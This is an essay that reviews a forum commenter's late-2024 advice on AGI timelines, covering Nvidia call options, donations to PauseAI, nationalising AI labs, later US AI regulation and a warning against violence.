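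Someone else was willing to bet against this. They expected cities like New York and beautiful places like Aspen to keep outpacing everywhere else because people want to live there anyway. They also blamed high building costs largely on regulation, which new technology won't necessarily fix. Both could be right about different plots of land, so the exception is much less safe than it sounds for someone who puts all their savings into one ordinary suburban house, which is also hard to sell quickly.

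### The Nvidia options

The riskiest item on the list was to buy call options on Nvidia. A call option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike, until a set date. The buyer pays a small sum for this right and loses only that sum if the share price never rises above the strike. Sapphire recommended the highest strike and the latest date available, and told people to "Hold for 100x or until conditions seriously change" and to spend only what they could afford to lose. Sapphire reasoned that money is plausibly useful and keeps possibilities open, and couldn't think of anything better.

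One reader looked up which Nvidia call options were available. The most extreme had a strike price of $290, expired on 15 January 2027 and cost $13.25 per share. At expiry, such an option is worth the share price minus $290, or nothing if the share price is lower than that. To return 100 times its cost, it would have to be worth $1,325 per share, so Nvidia's shares would have to reach $1,615.

Multiplying this by the number of shares gives the value of the whole company. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA's $6 Billion Dividend* (2026), the company is about to pay out $6.04 billion at 25 cents a share, which implies about 24.2 billion shares.

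| Share price at expiry | Value of Nvidia | Value of the option | Multiple of its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $139 | $3.4 trillion | $0 | 0 |
| $303.25 | $7.3 trillion | $13.25 | 1 |
| $414 | $10 trillion | $124 | 9 |
| $621 | $15 trillion | $331 | 25 |
| $1,615 | $39 trillion | $1,325 | 100 |

A value of $39 trillion is about a third more than the annual output of the United States in 2024. The reader who found the option calculated an 8-fold return if Nvidia reached $10 trillion and about 20-fold at $15 trillion, and doubted that Nvidia could go much higher. Both returns are slightly low, though the first is right if it means profit after subtracting the cost of the option.

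The top row of the table roughly matches Nvidia's current share price. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports that the shares closed down 7.81 per cent on 4 December 2026, after news that the company would probably miss a deadline for its quarterly filing. They had traded at $136.81 earlier that day, down 9.14 per cent, according to 每日经济新闻's Chinese news flash *英伟达股价跌幅超过9%* (2026). These figures imply a close of about $139. The price would have to more than double in six weeks for the option to be worth anything at expiry.

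Holders could have sold earlier, perhaps at a modest profit in late October 2025, when Nvidia first reached $5 trillion. Anyone who followed sapphire's advice and waited for a 100-fold return will almost certainly lose their whole investment.

The bet could have been reasonable even if it lost. If the option paid 25 times its price when Nvidia was worth $15 trillion and nothing otherwise, buying it made sense for anyone who thought Nvidia had more than a 4 per cent chance of reaching that value. Someone who expected AGI very soon might well have thought so. But even Jurkovic's forecast at the time, the end of 2027, was almost a year after the option expires. The bet could pay off only if investors saw AGI coming well in advance and expected Nvidia to keep most of the profits.

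Sapphire was broadly right about the technology, as AI did improve extremely fast over those two years, but wrong about the trade. Nvidia's shares are still about where they were in the last days of December 2024, between roughly $134 and $140.

The reader who priced the option preferred a bet on the whole American market. A fund that tracks the S&P 500 was trading at $582, and an option to buy it at $855 in January 2027 cost $1.80. If the fund had risen 50 per cent, that option would have been worth $18, ten times its cost. Xinhua reports that the index was at 7,297 on 4 December, which puts the fund at roughly $730. The fund has gained about 25 per cent, and the option is nearly worthless too.

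Sapphire's earlier share list did much better. When *Semi conductor AI stocks discussion* appeared in about November 2022, Nvidia cost around $16 a share, adjusted for a later split, and the price has since risen almost ninefold. Sapphire had reservations about Nvidia then, because it didn't manufacture its own chips and its shares cost 55 times annual earnings, against 17 times for TSMC. Ordinary shares also have no expiry date, so people who bought too early could wait.

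### Is it consistent to profit from AI?

Sapphire advised people to buy as much Nvidia exposure as they could afford to lose, but later criticized people who got rich by joining AI companies early. The two positions are in tension but don't flatly contradict each other, because the criticism was of people who present such work as altruism, and sapphire presented the Nvidia options as a way for ordinary people to protect themselves. Sapphire also reports giving away half of two cryptocurrency windfalls, before tax.

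The conflict of interest is harder to explain away. Sapphire had argued that financial ties to AI companies distorted the judgement of effective altruism's leaders. A large bet on Nvidia creates a similar tie, because it loses money if AI slows down, and the readers most likely to follow the advice are people who might otherwise campaign for a slowdown. The reader who priced the options pointed out that nationalisation could also hurt the bet, since more government intervention might cut Nvidia's profits.

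Another reader agreed with everything in the comment except the advice on money. They thought giving to groups trying to slow AI down, such as PauseAI, would do more good per dollar than buying Nvidia, even for someone entirely selfish.

Suppose that $10 million given to such groups cuts the risk of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, and that smaller gifts do proportionally less. Then $1,000 cuts the risk by one in 10 million. Across 8 billion people, that saves 800 lives on average, which is an extremely good use of $1,000. But the donor's own chance of survival also rises by only one in 10 million, which is worth $1 to someone who values their life at $10 million. On these numbers, the reader is right about altruists, but the selfish case fails because the benefit to the donor is worth only a thousandth of the gift.

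Someone replied that an altruist could invest first and give away more later, as long as they had a way to make sure they followed through. The same person thought that investments below $10 million had a negligible effect on how soon AGI would arrive. The first reader was not persuaded. A PauseAI volunteer who had left Amazon wrote that PauseAI had almost no paid staff or advertising budget. Another reply suggested the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on AI risk and similar problems. As it turned out, people who put their donations into the $290 option will probably have nothing left to give.

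### Should the government take over the labs?

Sapphire's main advice to people with connections and skill was "Try to get the labs nationalized as rapidly as possible", meaning that a government should take ownership or effective control of AI companies. Sapphire warned people not to rush in and spoil the plans of other good actors, but thought there probably wasn't time for much else. Sapphire expected that a nationalised project would at least have "a mandate to align AI broadly", and that nationalisation might slow progress somewhat.

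There is also a security argument, which sapphire didn't make. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing their models. A company that pauses to work on safety gains little if a rival has stolen its best model and carries on.

The mandate is the weakest part of sapphire's case, because its content depends on who writes it. The congressional commission that called for a Manhattan Project for AGI a month earlier didn't mention AI safety or alignment in its recommendations. In *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic feared that a government takeover might push out the safety experts and leave the project without the knowledge to make its models safe. To avoid this, people with relevant expertise would have to draw up plans and become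 known to officials beforehand. Jurkovic also expected little slowdown, since the government would still be racing other nuclear powers.

One participant in the thread asked how anyone could keep a nationalised project out of the control of bad people. They quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that nobody could set up such a project under trustworthy enough command, and that trying would only create "a still more dire competitor". The reply was that governments will take control sooner or later anyway, and that campaigners might at least influence when. The objector asked how they would do that and didn't get much of an answer.

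The two then disagreed about how many people could be trusted with that much power. One guessed that about 99 per cent of humanity, and 95 per cent of those leading AGI projects, have more empathy than sadism. The other thought that perhaps 8 to 10 per cent of people are narcissists, sadists or psychopaths, and that absolute power would corrupt many of the rest.

This objection matters most if alignment works. An AI system that nobody can control is about equally dangerous whoever built it, but one that reliably obeys its owners gives them enormous power. Sapphire's comment doesn't address that danger. That danger is a reason to support nationalisation under some governments but not others, and to settle who gives the orders before it happens.

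### Can this fit sapphire's fear of an arms race?

Sapphire advised nationalising the labs only a month after being horrified by the commission's proposal. The two positions are partly compatible, because sapphire feared a race with China, and a government could take over the American labs to end the competition between them without trying to beat anyone. The o3 results had also come out in the meantime, and sapphire may have decided that a race was already under way and would be less bad under public control.

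In practice the two are hard to separate. The officials most likely to want control of AGI are those who think it will decide which country is strongest, and they have the least reason to slow down. When Larks shared the commission's proposal, Karthik Tadepalli argued in the comments that restrictions on chip exports were already enough to start an arms race, because they amount to a declaration of hostility. Taking over the labs in the name of national security would be a much stronger declaration. To be consistent, sapphire would have to support nationalisation only if something, such as an agreement with China, also slowed development, but the comment doesn't include that condition.

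### What the US government has done since

By December 2026 the US government had gained considerable power over AI companies without taking ownership of them. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

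This falls well short of what sapphire wanted. Control over releases doesn't stop a company from training a stronger model and using it internally, and there is no public mandate to align AI. The administration was also refusing to release information about the framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, November 2026), so outsiders can't tell how much attention it pays to alignment.

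Some members of Congress want to go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals, none of them law, that would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, while Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to sapphire's aims. It would put government evaluators inside the companies and allow limits on how fast AI's capabilities grow, without nationalising anything. But it is a discussion draft, and most of it would not take effect for 18 months.

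### PauseAI and the warning against violence

Sapphire wrote that people should use their best judgement about whether a group has a good plan before following it. Sapphire thought PauseAI or a similar group might be acting wisely, but would neither vouch for PauseAI nor warn people against it.

Sapphire ended the comment by pleading with people not to do anything insane. Sapphire admitted to being drawn, like many rationalists, to thinking through crazy ideas, but wrote that "nothing terrorism adjacent is likely to go well". Sapphire's example was the attacks of 11 September 2001. The plot succeeded in destroying the towers, but it brought chaos and death to the Middle Eastern countries that the hijackers claimed to want to free from American and Israeli domination.

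One example proves little, but broader evidence supports sapphire here. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), the political scientist Max Abrahms examined 28 terrorist groups and found that they achieved only 7 per cent of their policy aims. Violence against AI companies would probably do no better. The companies keep copies of their models and could replace damaged equipment. The government would also have good reason to protect them and to treat peaceful campaigners as suspects.

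Sapphire expected some readers to find the warning unnecessary, and answered that people from the two communities had already committed "multiple ideological murders" and a fraud worth many billions of dollars (FTX). One reader downvoted the comment for making such a serious accusation about murder without evidence, and another guessed that sapphire meant a small splinter group.

In a separate comment, probably from the first half of 2024, sapphire was not particularly against "pivotal acts" (drastic steps to stop anyone from building dangerous AI) "if people are reasonable about it".
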